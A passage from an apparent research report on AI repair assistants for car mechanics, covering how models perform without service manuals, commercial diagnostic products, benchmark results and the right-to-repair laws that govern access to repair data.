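| Torque value | That small screws in a camera bracket need little force | 1 Nm for the camera, 0.12 Nm for the sensor |
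| Fault-code chart | Codes that all makers share | The maker's own codes and its tests for each |
| Wiring diagram | How to test a wire for a break | Wire colours, pin numbers and routes |
| Service bulletin | That one may exist | Nearly everything in it |
| Calibration procedure | That a disturbed camera needs checking | Software menus, conditions and tolerances |
| Live vehicle data | Roughly what a healthy reading looks like | The reading itself |

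A strong model can probably supply most of the middle column from memory, but little of the right-hand one.

No document contains a car's live data, so an assistant with every repair manual would still need a connection to the car. Independent workshops often have trouble getting one. According to 404 Media, investigators for a US government report interviewed 14 independent shops, and nine described limits on their access to vehicle data. One technician's scan tool could not reach the tyre-pressure system, among other gaps, and the shop had to take some cars to dealerships.

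### Who holds the documents

Carmakers sell service information through their own web portals, usually by subscription. Tesla used to charge $3,187 a year or $371.88 a month for its manuals, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla's Service Manuals Now Free Of Charge, Grab Them While You Can*. When Tesla made the manuals free, it raised the price of its diagnostic software to $3,000 a year or $500 a month. A workshop can therefore read the full windshield procedure for free but may have to pay for the software to change the fan setting.

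Licensed aggregators offer many carmakers' information through one subscription. ALLDATA has provided bulletins, diagrams and carmakers' procedures online since 2001, and in 2007 it added a collision product that includes calibrations for driver-assistance systems. Its main American rival, Mitchell 1, sells ProDemand, which Vehicle Service Pros describes as combining carmakers' repair information, wiring diagrams and bulletins with "Real Fixes" drawn from experts' experience with actual repairs.

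Aggregators do not always keep all the information for a job in one place. Mitchell 1 sells an add-on that combines mechanical and collision information for repairs that need both, such as those involving driver-assistance systems. Finding a specification can take time even within a single product. In June 2026, Mitchell 1 introduced a quicker display for common specifications, such as wheel torque and belt routing, so that technicians would not have to scroll through tables (Mitchell 1, 2026).

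Free sources other than Tesla's manuals vary widely in quality. Open Labor Project's *2021-2024 Tesla Model 3 Windshield Molding Torque Specs* lists 12 torque values, with 25 Nm as the primary one and a warning that some of the critical values are estimates. The torque table in Tesla's windshield procedure has no value above 1 Nm. The two pages may cover different cars and fasteners, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But a web search for the torque of a Tesla windshield screw could easily return Open Labor Project's list, and a mechanic who applied 25 Nm to a screw meant for 1 Nm would almost certainly break it.

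Mechanics also trade advice on forums, some public and some for members of the trade. Forum posts can describe a common fault that the maker has not yet documented, which is one reason aggregators sell known fixes alongside factory text. Unauthorised archives of factory manuals also circulate online. They may contain the genuine text, but nobody is obliged to keep them up to date, and a company that built a product on one would be taking a legal risk.

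### Prices and lost work

*Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of what this costs workshops. All three authors belong to organisations that campaign for repair rights: the repair site iFixit, the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, and FULU. They urge legislators to make service information free. iFixit also has a commercial interest, since it sells a repair assistant that could use free manuals.

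Wiens and colleagues checked manufacturers' software prices, read the contracts and surveyed independent shops. They report that every brand except Tesla charges thousands of dollars a year for service manuals. The annual price can overstate the cost for an occasional user, who may need only a month's subscription. Tesla's old monthly price was less than an eighth of its annual one. But a general workshop repairs many brands, so it would need a subscription to each, or to an aggregator.

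In the survey, 88% of mechanics had turned away at least one repair in the past year because they could not get or afford the software. About one in five repairs at independent shops needed a manufacturer's software. On those repairs, mechanics reported spending a median of 1.25 hours buying, downloading, logging in and waiting. Wiens and colleagues calculate that this adds up to 83 million hours a year nationwide, worth about $12 billion at typical shop rates.

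The national figures in *Closing Shop* depend on who answered the survey. In March 2026, a Massachusetts shop owner posted a link to a PIRG repair survey on a technicians' forum after a young man brought the survey into his shop. His post, *Right to Repair Survey* (Ferraina, 2026), mentions few complaints, although he had almost stopped working on German cars because reprogramming them took so long. If this was the survey behind *Closing Shop*, some respondents probably volunteered, and mechanics with a grievance are more likely to volunteer. A median estimated from memory is also a weak basis for a national total.

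The figures for lost time and refused repairs concern software, not documents. A mechanic with a complete manual would still have to log in and wait. Carscoops (2026), drawing on reporting by The Detroit News, also found that independent shops can generally get factory repair information, but that tools and subscriptions are becoming more expensive. Most professional shops can therefore get the documents, but at a high price. An AI developer may need separate permission to index them.

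### The assistants on sale

Companies that already hold service information have an advantage in building assistants, and several have built them. ALLDATA launched Diagnostic Intelligence in Europe in July 2026 (ALLDATA, 2026). A technician enters a fault code or a symptom and receives a ranked list of probable causes, the maker's test procedures, known fixes and shortcut tests. ALLDATA says the product draws on makers' repair information, "real-world repair intelligence" and AI-assisted insights that "expand diagnostic coverage". It does not explain whether those insights come from documents or from what a model learned in training. This matters to mechanics because they presumably need the insights most when the documents don't cover a problem. ALLDATA promises more accurate diagnosis but gives no error rate.

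Bosch, which makes car parts and workshop equipment, has added an assistant to its ESI[tronic] diagnostic software with the last update of 2026. According to Bosch's *Efficiently find the right repair solution*, it analyses diagnostic data, repair instructions and manufacturer information, and technicians can ask it questions throughout a repair. Bosch says the assistant draws on original documents from vehicle manufacturers as well as Bosch's own material. In 2025, Bosch expanded its own material with 400 troubleshooting instructions covering about 4,000 vehicles, 2,481 documents on known fixes covering about 25,000, and more than 31,000 wiring diagrams. Because the fixes cover about six times as many vehicles as the troubleshooting instructions, the assistant may have a known fix for many cars but no new step-by-step test.

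iFixit's assistant, FixBot, started from open material. iFixit lists its sources as 125,000 repair guides, a question-and-answer forum and a large store of PDF manuals. Carmakers' and other manufacturers' service manuals appear on iFixit's pricing page under a paid plan marked as coming soon, together with a feature that lets users upload manuals of their own. Uploading would move the problem of access to the customer, who may have bought the manual under terms that forbid it. There is also an edition for repair businesses.

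Some companies rely on records of past repairs more than on manuals. The Swedish parts distributor Meko announced a diagnostic service in March 2026 that uses a decade of repair records from its own workshop chains, S&P Global reports. Such records belong to the company that did the work, so carmakers cannot withhold them. They can show which failed part usually causes a given fault code. They are much less useful for a car released last month, or for finding the exact torque for a screw.

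### What models know without the manuals

No published test compares these products' answers with and without service information. Some research has measured what models know about repair from training alone, but it used questions suited to general knowledge.

In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, Kumar, Amin and colleagues (2025) compiled DiagnosticMCQ, a set of 876 multiple-choice questions, from licensed practice material for the Automotive Service Excellence (ASE) exams, the main certification for American mechanics. They tested only small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and gave them no documents. The best, Llama 3.1 8B, got 46.9% right. Always choosing B, the most common answer, would have scored 28%.

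Kumar and colleagues, from Hitachi, also trained a small model on car repair. They used phrases from internal documents and technical manuals to search the web, collected more than 700,000 pages, filtered them, and had a larger model rewrite and expand the text. After further training on practice tasks, their model scored 45.3%, against 36.5% for the standard version of the model it was built on. Open web pages therefore contain enough about car repair to raise a small model's score by nearly nine points. The score depends partly on the question format. When the team worked the answer options into the wording of the question and asked for a written answer, their model's score fell to 38.3%, and Phi-3.5 mini's fell from 43.8% to 23.4%.

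These low scores are a poor guide to how current assistants perform, because current assistants use far larger models. The questions, like those in medical exams, also leave out details that nobody is expected to memorise, such as one manufacturer's wiring colours.

Real questions from people with broken devices are harder to answer. In *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected 991 questions from Reddit, of which 350 were about data recovery, 335 about phones, 306 about computers and none about cars. For each field, a technician with more than ten years' experience wrote reference solutions, drawing on the most popular Reddit comments, and a second technician checked them. Six models then answered the questions in English and Bangla without looking anything up. GPT-5.4 mini graded the answers for correctness,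 completeness, practicality and safety.

GPT-5.4 did best overall, with a combined score of 0.84 out of 1 on English data-recovery questions. The grader is from the same model family, which may have raised GPT-5.4's score slightly. Phone repair was the hardest field, and the grader judged less than a quarter of the answers from Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 to be safe. Many of these answers lacked warnings about batteries or other hazards. The prompt called for concise answers, which may explain some of the missing warnings.

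Models often gave generic advice about Face ID, Apple's facial recognition, for example when it had stopped working on an iPhone 12 mini after a battery replacement. Rahman and colleagues point out that Apple controls the calibration processes, diagnostic software and documentation for such repairs, and suggest that unequal access to this knowledge may be part of the cause. Modern cars have the same problem with replacement parts that need calibration. But the study didn't give the models the missing information, so it can't show that access would have helped. Only 11 of the phone questions were about Face ID and other biometrics.

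Most of the errors the team describes have another cause. For instance, models recommended running repair software on a failing disk before copying it, or overlooked a basic electrical test on a circuit board. Experienced technicians avoid such mistakes by judging what to do first, and a service manual might not have prevented them.

### Warnings that assistants leave out

In other tests, the assistant already has access to the manual. For a competition at a software engineering conference in 2026, BMW supplied an assistant that answers drivers' questions from the owner's manual. The entrants built programs that wrote questions designed to make the assistant leave out a relevant warning. For example, if a driver asks how to turn on adaptive cruise control in bad weather, a good answer mentions that the weather can obstruct the system's sensors. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev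 and Pasini, 2026) reports results for BMW's assistant and an open-source one, each with two manuals and two models.

The table shows the share of questions on which the answer missed a warning. The baseline program had a model write natural-sounding questions about randomly chosen warnings. The Exida program, which had the highest failure rate overall, invented a realistic situation before writing each question. Ranges show the results for the two manuals.

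| Assistant and model | Baseline questions | Exida's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source, GPT-4o mini | 34–35% | 65–67% |
| Open-source, GPT-5 Chat | 30–38% | 73–88% |
| BMW, GPT-4o mini | 23–24% | 45% |
| BMW, GPT-5 Chat | 20–21% | 37% |

In the accounting formula, c is 1 here because the manual with the warning was always in the corpus. The failures therefore come from search or use, which the competition didn't separate. BMW's assistant did better than the open-source one with the same model and manuals, so its engineering must have made a difference. A newer model helped BMW's assistant somewhat but didn't help the open-source one.

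Ordinary drivers would probably see fewer failures, because all the programs targeted warnings and many real questions involve none. GPT-4o mini also judged the answers, and it makes mistakes. It scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect, on 1,000 examples that people had checked. Some test questions are also strange. For example, Exida's program asked whether a driver rushing to the airport in freezing weather could pull over to check the child seat, and it is debatable whether the answer should include instructions for installing one.

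Even so, a failure rate of about 20% on the plainer questions is high for warnings that the carmaker wrote and supplied. Rony, Süß and colleagues (2023) had earlier found in *CarExpert* that BMW's retrieval system gave better car-specific answers than general models. *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) explains that BMW's engineers check the system's facts against the owner's manual. An answer can agree with the manual and still omit a warning that would have prevented an accident. The risk could be greater for workshop assistants, because warnings like the one about Tesla's drill clutch appear in the middle of long procedures.

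### When the search misses the right manual

There appears to be no published experiment in which one repair model answers the same vehicle questions with and without service information. *Less Is More* (Rakshit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Bosch and two German universities, comes closest. It introduces AutoQA, a set of 885 questions from 200 workshop manuals. Each question comes with a photograph from the web, to imitate a mechanic photographing a part and asking about it, and is supposed to need evidence from two manuals.

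The system searched the manuals and passed ten pages to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read images. For 79% of questions, at least one of those pages came from a correct manual. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the model's accuracy on these questions was 63.4%, compared with 47.8% when the search missed both correct manuals. Under stricter grading by Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 43.2% and 20.4%.

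If we take these percentages as u and f, the manuals raised overall accuracy by about 12 points under the lenient judge and 18 under the strict one. Retrieval added much less on medical exams and much more on questions about company filings.

The estimate could be too high because the researchers compared questions on which the search succeeded with those on which it failed, rather than withholding manuals at random, and a question that is easy to search for may also be easy to answer. It could also be too low, because a search counted as successful if it found any page of a correct manual, even the wrong page, so accuracy with the right passage could be well above 63.4%. The fallback figure doesn't quite measure accuracy without documents either, because the model still had pages from other manuals, and related cars often share parts and procedures.

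The questions are rough. GPT-4o wrote and filtered them, and when people checked 50, they found that 80% were answerable but only 46% needed both manuals. Other researchers can't easily improve the questions, because the manuals are proprietary and Rakshit and colleagues do not redistribute them.

AutoQA gives more reliable evidence about search. Matching a photograph directly against the manuals found a correct one 19% of the time, while searching with the words of the question found one 82% of the time. A mechanic who photographs a broken bracket would do better to add the car's model and the name of the part.

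### A comparison that Tesla's manuals would allow

Tesla's manuals would allow a controlled experiment, because anyone can read them and check an assistant's answers against them. *17 - Electrical*, a chapter of the manual for the Model 3 from 2024 onward, lists torque specifications, wiring harnesses, radar sensors and cameras. Revisions to the procedure pages are dated, so an experimenter could pick facts that Tesla published after an AI model's training ended.

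The questions should come in three groups: general workshop knowledge, details specific to one model, and details that Tesla has changed since the model's training. The same model would then answer all of them under five conditions:

1. No documents, which measures model memory.
2. A web search that excludes Tesla's manuals, which measures how well the model does with forums, free lists and other substitutes.
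3. The right page and the pages it links to, which measures use.
4. A search of the complete manual, which measures search and use together.
5. An old edition, or the page for a similar car, which measures how often the model falls for a convincing wrong document.

The fifth condition would be easy to set up. Tesla has another windshield procedure with almost the same opening notes as the one for HW4 cars, and a search could well return both. Mechanics should grade the answers and record missing warnings and correct refusals separately from wrong values.

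Comparing the fourth condition with the second shows how much access to the manual helps, and comparing it with the third shows how much poor search reduces performance. The formula predicts that access will make little difference to the general questions and a large difference to the other two groups.

Tesla is an unusual case, though, because its manuals have been free for years. AI models have probably learned parts of them, and would answer better from memory about a Tesla than about a car whose manual is behind a paywall. The recently changed details would correct for some of this. Tesla also has only a few car models, so the right page is easier to find than it would be among dozens of brands. ALLDATA and Bosch could run the same test on a much wider range of cars, since each already has the documents and an assistant.

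## What have right-to-repair disputes opened, and to whom?

Right-to-repair laws require manufacturers to offer owners and independent repairers what their own dealers get. Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a law firm's survey, counts 13 American states with such a law for at least one kind of product, up from seven in September 2024. Under the laws that cover cars, an independent mechanic can buy the manufacturer's repair information, but a company that wants to load it into an AI assistant usually still needs the manufacturer's permission.

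The disputes began with documents such as manuals and wiring diagrams, which an AI assistant can search. They have since moved towards two things that documents cannot replace: software tools that reset, program or calibrate parts of a car, and the live data a car produces as it runs.

The table lists the main measures and shows whether a company building a repair assistant would qualify for access under each. The answers in the last column are based on plain readings of the texts or of published summaries, not on court rulings.

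| Measure | Status | Who gets access | Would the company qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts law | In force, with an appeal pending in July 2026 | Owners and independent repair shops | Only under an agreement with the carmaker |
| National agreement of 2014 | Voluntary | Owners and independent repair shops | Probably as in Massachusetts |
| Maine law | In force, amended in April 2026 | Owners and independent repair shops | Not in its own right |
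| REPAIR Act | Passed a House subcommittee in February 2026 | Owners and independent repair shops | Probably not in its own right |
| SAFE Repair Act | A proposal with no sponsor in early 2026 | Customers and repair shops | Probably not |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act | Passed a House committee in May 2026 | The same groups as the 2014 agreement | Probably as in Massachusetts |
| Deere settlement | Filed in July 2026, subject to court approval | Owners and independent repairers of farm equipment | Arguably, but without a clear right to copy |
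| EU Regulation 2018/858 | In force | Independent operators, including publishers of technical information | Probably |

### The Massachusetts law and the 2014 agreement

Massachusetts completed its car repair law in 2013, and other American measures have borrowed from it. The current text, *Section 2* from the Massachusetts General Court (the state legislature), covers cars from model year 2002 onward. Carmakers must sell owners and independent repair shops the same diagnostic and repair information that dealers get through the maker's online system, including technical updates. They must provide it in the same form and on "fair and reasonable terms", with subscriptions by the day, month or year. They must also sell the diagnostic tools that dealers use.

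The law lets carmakers hold back information that is needed to reset immobilisers and other security modules but would also be useful to thieves. The National Automotive Service Task Force, an industry body, runs a separate system through which owners and shops can get it.

For assistants, the most important clause concerns "third party service information providers", the category that best fits aggregators such as ALLDATA. Carmakers must supply diagnostic repair information to each provider with which they have "appropriate licensing, contractual or confidentiality agreements". The information is only for building diagnostic tools and service information publications and systems. An assistant for mechanics could well count as a service information system. But on a plain reading, the duty begins only once there is an agreement, and nothing in the section obliges a carmaker to sign one, so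 a start-up can't use the clause to demand a carmaker's manuals.

The purpose limit also matters to companies that already have an agreement. A provider could reasonably argue that searching the documents to answer a mechanic's question falls within the permitted purpose. It would have a much weaker case for passing the documents to a developer that trains general-purpose models. The clause also frees the carmaker from responsibility for the content of third-party systems once it has supplied the information, so if an assistant misreads a wiring diagram, the mechanic can't use this law to hold the carmaker responsible.

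Enforcement also differs between repairers and publishers. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 6*, an owner or independent repair shop that can't get information must first notify the carmaker through the task force and give it 30 days. The section has no such procedure for information providers, but it treats any violation of the law as an unfair business practice.

Carmakers and the aftermarket (the independent trade in parts and repairs) soon extended the arrangement nationwide through a *Memorandum of Understanding* (AAIA, CARE, Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and Global Automakers, 2014), signed by two trade associations for each side. The agreement applies the "essential provisions" of the Massachusetts law to light vehicles, according to *Automakers and Aftermarket Move to Preserve Consumer Choice in Auto Repair* (Sheehan, 2014), written on behalf of one of the signatories.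 It probably treats information providers as the Massachusetts law does. Faegre Drinker calls the agreement a "de facto national repair-access standard", but it depends on carmakers' consent rather than a statute.

### The dispute over live data

Many newer cars send data wirelessly to the maker's servers, a practice called telematics. A mechanic who plugs a scan tool into the diagnostic port may not get all of this data. Massachusetts voters approved an addition to the state's right-to-repair law in 2020 to address this.

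From model year 2022, a carmaker that uses telematics must equip its cars with a standardised, open platform that can transmit all mechanical data. Owners get the data through a mobile app. With the owner's permission, an independent shop can read it too, for as long as the repair takes or for a period the owner agrees to. Access includes sending commands to the car when a repair needs them. The text does not name app developers or AI companies among those that may connect directly. An owner could presumably pass readings to an AI assistant, but this is less useful than a live connection.

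The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, challenged the addition in federal court in 2020. Faegre Drinker reports that a judge dismissed the remaining claims in February 2025 and that the Alliance appealed the next month. At the end of July 2026, the appeal was still pending and the law was in operation.

Maine voters approved a similar law in 2023. According to Faegre Drinker, it requires access to on-board diagnostic systems on fair and reasonable terms, again for cars from model year 2002 and with an exception for immobilisers. A successful private claimant can receive the greater of $10,000 or three times the damages. NOLN's *Right to Repair Legislation* (2026) reported in January that the state's governor had vetoed a bill that would have restricted access to repair data. In April 2026, Maine passed a follow-up law that creates a commission to track compliance.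 Neither law gives publishers of manuals a separate right.

Opponents in Maine argued that the law was unnecessary. One witness, whose testimony the Maine Legislature published, told lawmakers that the 2014 agreement had already established the right to repair. Carmakers had reaffirmed that agreement in July 2023 with the Automotive Service Association and the Society of Collision Repair Specialists. According to Seyfarth's *History Repeats Itself As Automakers Strike Deal With Independent Repair Facilities* (2023), they declared that independent shops should have the same diagnostic and repair information as authorised dealers.

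The new agreement mentions telematics, but SEMA Action Network's *Right to Repair Agreement Distracts From Need to Pass the REPAIR Act* objects that it is not binding and covers only data available through the diagnostic port, using systems that carmakers control. SEMA represents makers of specialist car parts, who have a commercial interest in wider access. Its objection still matters for live diagnosis, because a carmaker could honour the agreement without sharing its wireless data.

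### Three federal proposals

The REPAIR Act would go further than the national agreement. According to CollisionWeek (2026), it would require carmakers to give owners and independent repair facilities the same vehicle-generated data, repair information and tools that the carmakers and their authorised dealers have. Supporters first introduced a version in 2022. In January 2026, Bill Hanvey, the head of the Auto Care Association, asked Congress to include the latest version, H.R. 1566, in a larger transport bill (*Testimony of Bill Hanvey*, 2026). A House subcommittee approved H.R. 1566 in February.

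Carmakers and some repair associations proposed the SAFE Repair Act in early 2025, according to S&P Global. Fleet Maintenance's *OEMs and aftermarket clash over competing Right-to-Repair bills* compares it with the REPAIR Act. Both bills would promise the data and tools needed for proper repairs, but SAFE puts more emphasis on following the maker's procedures, inspecting cars after a collision and protecting data. SAFE had no sponsor in Congress as of the comparison in early 2026. Neither the comparison nor CollisionWeek's account of the REPAIR Act mentions a right for companies that publish repair information.

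The House Energy and Commerce Committee then added narrower right-to-repair provisions to the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, H.R. 7389, and approved the bill on 21 May by 48 votes to 1. Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* reports that the bill was due to become part of a larger House transport bill. Congress had not enacted a federal repair law by the end of July, according to Faegre Drinker. In August, Davidson, a co-sponsor of the REPAIR Act, used *Congress should protect Americans' right to repair their own cars* to call for a floor vote and complain that the committee's version left out wireless repair data.

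The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026) would make a limited change. It would turn carmakers' voluntary promise into a legal duty by requiring them to comply with sections 1 through 5 of the 2014 agreement for vehicles of up to 14,000 pounds. SEMA News' *U.S. House Committee Advances Legislation to Enact Right-to-Repair Provisions* confirms that the approved bill includes this requirement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American regulator for competition and consumer protection, could punish violations as it punishes unfair or deceptive practices. But the bill would not let the FTC enforce later updates to the agreement, so the enforceable terms would stay as they were in 2014.

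The bill defines "covered repair information and tools" to include repair procedures, wiring diagrams, software and training material. It uses this broad definition for a market study, not to impose a new duty to disclose. The FTC would have four years to report on access to such information and to wireless data. Collision Repair Mag's *Right to Repair* also reports that the bill does not directly require carmakers to share wireless data.

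An AI company might claim to be a "motor vehicle repair facility", which the bill defines as anyone who performs diagnosis, maintenance or repair in the ordinary course of business. A diagnostic assistant arguably diagnoses cars. Even if a court agreed, the company would gain little, because the duty to disclose comes from the 2014 agreement, not from this definition.

### What carmakers and repairers disagree about

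Carmakers say that independent shops already have the information they need, and many collision repairers agree. S&P Global reports that the SCRS opposed the REPAIR Act on that ground in a letter to Congress. Jerry McNee, a shop owner and SCRS member, told the House subcommittee that the bill would give shops like McNee's nothing they didn't already have, and called the idea that carmakers lock out independents a myth.

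Bill Hanvey of the Auto Care Association gave the same subcommittee examples of shops that had been locked out. Mechanics had to put one car into a dealer service mode to change its windshield wipers. Another car needed a dealer's code after a battery change. Shari Pheasant, who co-owns a repair shop in Nevada, told Fleet Maintenance that technicians sometimes get 75% to 80% of the way through a job before the scan tool requires a dealer code.

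These accounts may not conflict. McNee's shop pays for the makers' tools and training, and collision repairers specialise in work that depends heavily on written procedures. Hanvey's and Pheasant's examples concern access to software, not missing documents. Cost also explains part of the difference. Ben Johnson of Repairify, which supplies diagnostic tools, said a maker's own tool can cost $2,000 and a shop serving every brand can't afford 22 of them. Johnson added that carmakers generally comply well, with exceptions among European brands, and that makers of commercial vehicles are harder to deal with.

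Hanvey testified that repairs at dealers cost 36% more on average, but Wiens and colleagues give the same percentage for dealership rates in Massachusetts alone, from a 2020 report, so it may not hold for the whole country. Hanvey also cited the Auto Care Association's own survey, in which independent shops sent one in five repairs to dealers because of restrictions on data. Neither figure shows how often a missing document was the obstacle.

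Carmakers also cite safety. Hilary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation told Congress that safety systems had failed after shops skipped steps or used cheaper parts. In one notorious case, a Dallas body shop glued a replacement roof onto a Honda Fit, contrary to Honda's guidelines. The car later crashed, and the couple inside were trapped and severely burned. A jury found the shop 75% responsible, and the shop faced damages of $31.5 million. Its manager testified that the insurer had guided the choice of repair.

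That case supports following the maker's procedures but gives little reason to restrict access to them. An assistant that could quote Honda's roof procedure might have warned the technician, though it couldn't have made an insurer pay for the better repair. Pressure from insurers also helps explain why collision repairers oppose the REPAIR Act. Aaron Schulenburg, who heads the SCRS, points out that several insurers support the bill, and says the SAFE proposal would leave decisions about repairs to customers instead.

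Lawmakers have accepted part of the carmakers' case on security. Massachusetts, for example, makes an exception for immobilisers. Telematics is a greater worry, because a system that lets repairers send commands to a car could let an attacker do so too. In response, Massachusetts requires secure communication, and allows carmakers to demand authorisation for the on-board diagnostic system only if an independent body runs a common scheme for all makes. Repairers can thus accept security checks without agreeing that each carmaker should decide who passes them.

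Of the arguments against sharing repair data, the one about intellectual property is the most relevant to AI assistants. Cain warned that the REPAIR Act would release far more data than repairs need and could help competitors copy parts without paying for the research behind them. The bill's supporters have added intellectual property protections to the latest version. Faegre Drinker reports that the FTC, which reviewed the general debate in 2021, acknowledged the importance of intellectual property but found many of the manufacturers' other reasons less persuasive. The argument is stronger against a company that indexes a carmaker's whole library than against a mechanic who looks up one repair.

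Car dealers prefer the committee's narrower bill. Their association, NADA, argues in *Oppose the REPAIR Act (H.R. 1556/S. 1379)* that the narrower bill makes the 2014 agreement binding and leaves privacy, cybersecurity and safety for the FTC to study. That would answer the complaint that nobody can enforce the agreement, but mechanics might wait until about 2030 for the findings on wireless data.

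### What Deere agreed to open

The FTC and several states sued the farm equipment maker Deere & Company in January 2025 for reserving its full repair software for authorised dealers. They announced a settlement on 8 July 2026. Raza (2026) reports in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* that Deere had called the lawsuit baseless and argued that it couldn't monopolise repair services because it doesn't provide them directly.

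The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) sets out the settlement terms. Deere neither admits nor denies the claims. The filed copy was still unsigned, and the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit* noted that the settlement needed the court's approval. Deere promised to comply in the meantime. The order lasts ten years once the judge signs it.

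Deere must offer, by licence, subscription or sale, owners and independent repairers resources equivalent to those it gives dealers. An appendix lists 27 capabilities, including viewing manuals, clearing fault codes, reading live and stored data, calibrating settings and reprogramming electronic parts.

An outside company could hardly reconstruct some of the documents. Deere's technical assistance centre produces solutions for dealers who meet difficult faults. Owners and independent repairers must be able to search those solutions, most of them by the end of 2026. The order does not give them access to the reports that dealers send in about individual faults, or to information that Deere has never distributed. Deere's own assistant could therefore still draw on a fuller repair history than anyone else's.

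Prices must be "fair and reasonable", and the order gives seven factors for judging them:

- the net cost to a dealer of similar items
- Deere's cost of preparing, maintaining and distributing the item
- other farm equipment makers' prices
- what owners and independent repairers can afford
- how Deere distributes the item
- how much people use it
- inflation

In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), the FTC's chairman explained that the affordability factor is meant to stop Deere from pricing tools out of reach. The factor covering use could work against the developer of an assistant, since a service with thousands of users would draw on the documents far more than one farmer would.

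The order also requires that access to manuals and diagrams include "any AI-enhanced search functions". If Deere gives its dealers an assistant that searches the manuals, farmers should be able to get an equivalent one. For new tools, Deere's duty starts once more than half of its American dealer locations have access to them. Massachusetts repair shops might make a similar claim for cars, because state law entitles them to the content of a carmaker's repair information system in the same form that dealers get.

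Access to Deere's assistant differs from access to the material for building a rival. The order defines an independent repairer as a person or business that is "engaged in or wishes to engage in" diagnosing, maintaining or repairing Deere equipment. A company with a diagnostic assistant could argue that it fits this definition. It could also become an owner by buying or leasing a tractor, since the definition of an owner includes corporations. In either case, it would receive the resources under Deere's licence, which need not transfer any intellectual property. The order does not expressly grant a right to copy the manuals into an index, train a model on them or pass them to customers.

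Earlier voluntary agreements for farm equipment had worked poorly. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that the promised tools and parts were often unavailable, worse than those dealers had, or unreasonably expensive, and that the agreements had few or no means of enforcement. Under the new order, Deere has to explain its prices and report complaints to the regulators, initially every 60 days. If it breaches the order, it could be held in contempt of court. But the order applies only to Deere's farm equipment, so it gives nobody a right to a carmaker's manuals.

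### Other state laws and digital locks

Colorado is the only state whose repair laws cover farm equipment, and its laws also cover consumer electronics and powered wheelchairs. Its electronics law requires manufacturers to provide documentation, parts, tools and embedded software on fair and reasonable terms, but exempts motor vehicles. According to Faegre Drinker, Colorado's repair laws name no specific enforcement mechanism and set no civil penalties. People can sue for repair of the device, repayment of repair costs or damages, so enforcement depends on whether they think a lawsuit is worthwhile.

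Maryland has gone further on price, though only for powered wheelchairs. Manufacturers there must provide documentation essentially free, and must disclose even a trade secret if a repair can't be completed without it. But the right still belongs to owners and independent repairers.

Digital locks on a machine's software create a different legal problem for repairers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing locks that protect copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. The exemptions adopted in October 2024 let people bypass locks on the software in cars and tractors when necessary for diagnosis, repair or lawful modification. Another exemption lets owners, and those acting for them, access and share a vehicle's operational data, including telematics data.

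The Justice Department and the FTC had urged the Copyright Office to support repair exemptions that March. Carmakers had opposed a wider exemption in an earlier round. The Auto Alliance argued in 2018 that outside repairers could already get the tools they needed under the 2014 agreement.

The exemptions give only limited help. They permit bypassing a lock but generally don't permit companies to sell tools for doing so, and most mechanics can't write such tools themselves. The exemptions also don't require manufacturers to provide a code, a manual or a working connection. The repair exemption covers the programs that run the vehicle, but it doesn't permit bypassing a lock to gain unauthorised access to other copyrighted works, so a developer can't use it to break into a carmaker's online library and copy the manuals.

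### Europe's wider definition

EU Regulation 2018/858, which has applied to new vehicle approvals since September 2020, gives access to a broader group. Its definition of "independent operators" covers companies directly or indirectly involved in repairing and maintaining vehicles, and expressly includes repairers, makers of repair tools, roadside assistance services and "publishers of technical information". A company whose assistant explains repair procedures to mechanics could reasonably claim to qualify as such a publisher, without being a repairer itself.

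The form of access is also better suited to software. Carmakers must give independent operators standardised, non-discriminatory access to repair and maintenance information as machine-readable datasets. In Massachusetts, a shop is entitled to whatever form dealers receive, which could be a website that shows one page at a time. Building a RAG system from a dataset takes much less work to collect and split documents, and makes it easier to label each passage with its vehicle and edition.

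European carmakers may charge "reasonable and proportionate" fees for access to repair information, but the fees must not discourage access by failing to reflect how much an operator uses the information. A publisher serves many workshops at once, so a fair fee for a single workshop is a poor guide to what a publisher should pay. Courts have had to consider how the rule applies to publishers. In *ADPA and Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in October 2022, an association of data publishers was among those challenging the fees charged by the maker of Peugeot cars.

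The same court ruled on secure gateways in October 2023. The repair chain A.T.U. and the glass repairer Carglass had challenged Fiat Chrysler, which required independent operators to register, pay for a subscription and connect through its servers before they could fully use a car's diagnostic functions. The company defended these conditions as protection against hackers. The court held that carmakers may not impose conditions on access beyond those in the regulation, even for functions that write to the car's systems. The ruling concerned diagnostic access more than manuals, but it protects the live connection to the car that an AI assistant would need after finding the right page of the manual.

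Europe's ecodesign rules for other products are narrower. Manufacturers of appliances such as washing machines, and since June 2025 of phones and tablets, must give professional repairers access to repair information. They can require applicants to show technical competence and insurance, and can charge a reasonable fee. A software company with no repair business would struggle to qualify. In practice, repairers' access also depends on how actively national authorities enforce the rules.

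Even under the vehicle regulation, an AI company would have to work out what it may do with the data, because the regulation predates today's assistants and does not mention training a model. A publisher that receives a dataset to provide repair information has a good argument for searching it and explaining the relevant procedure to a mechanic, but a weaker one for using it to train a general-purpose model that answers questions with no link to the source.

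## Do clinical assistants with licensed journals give better answers?

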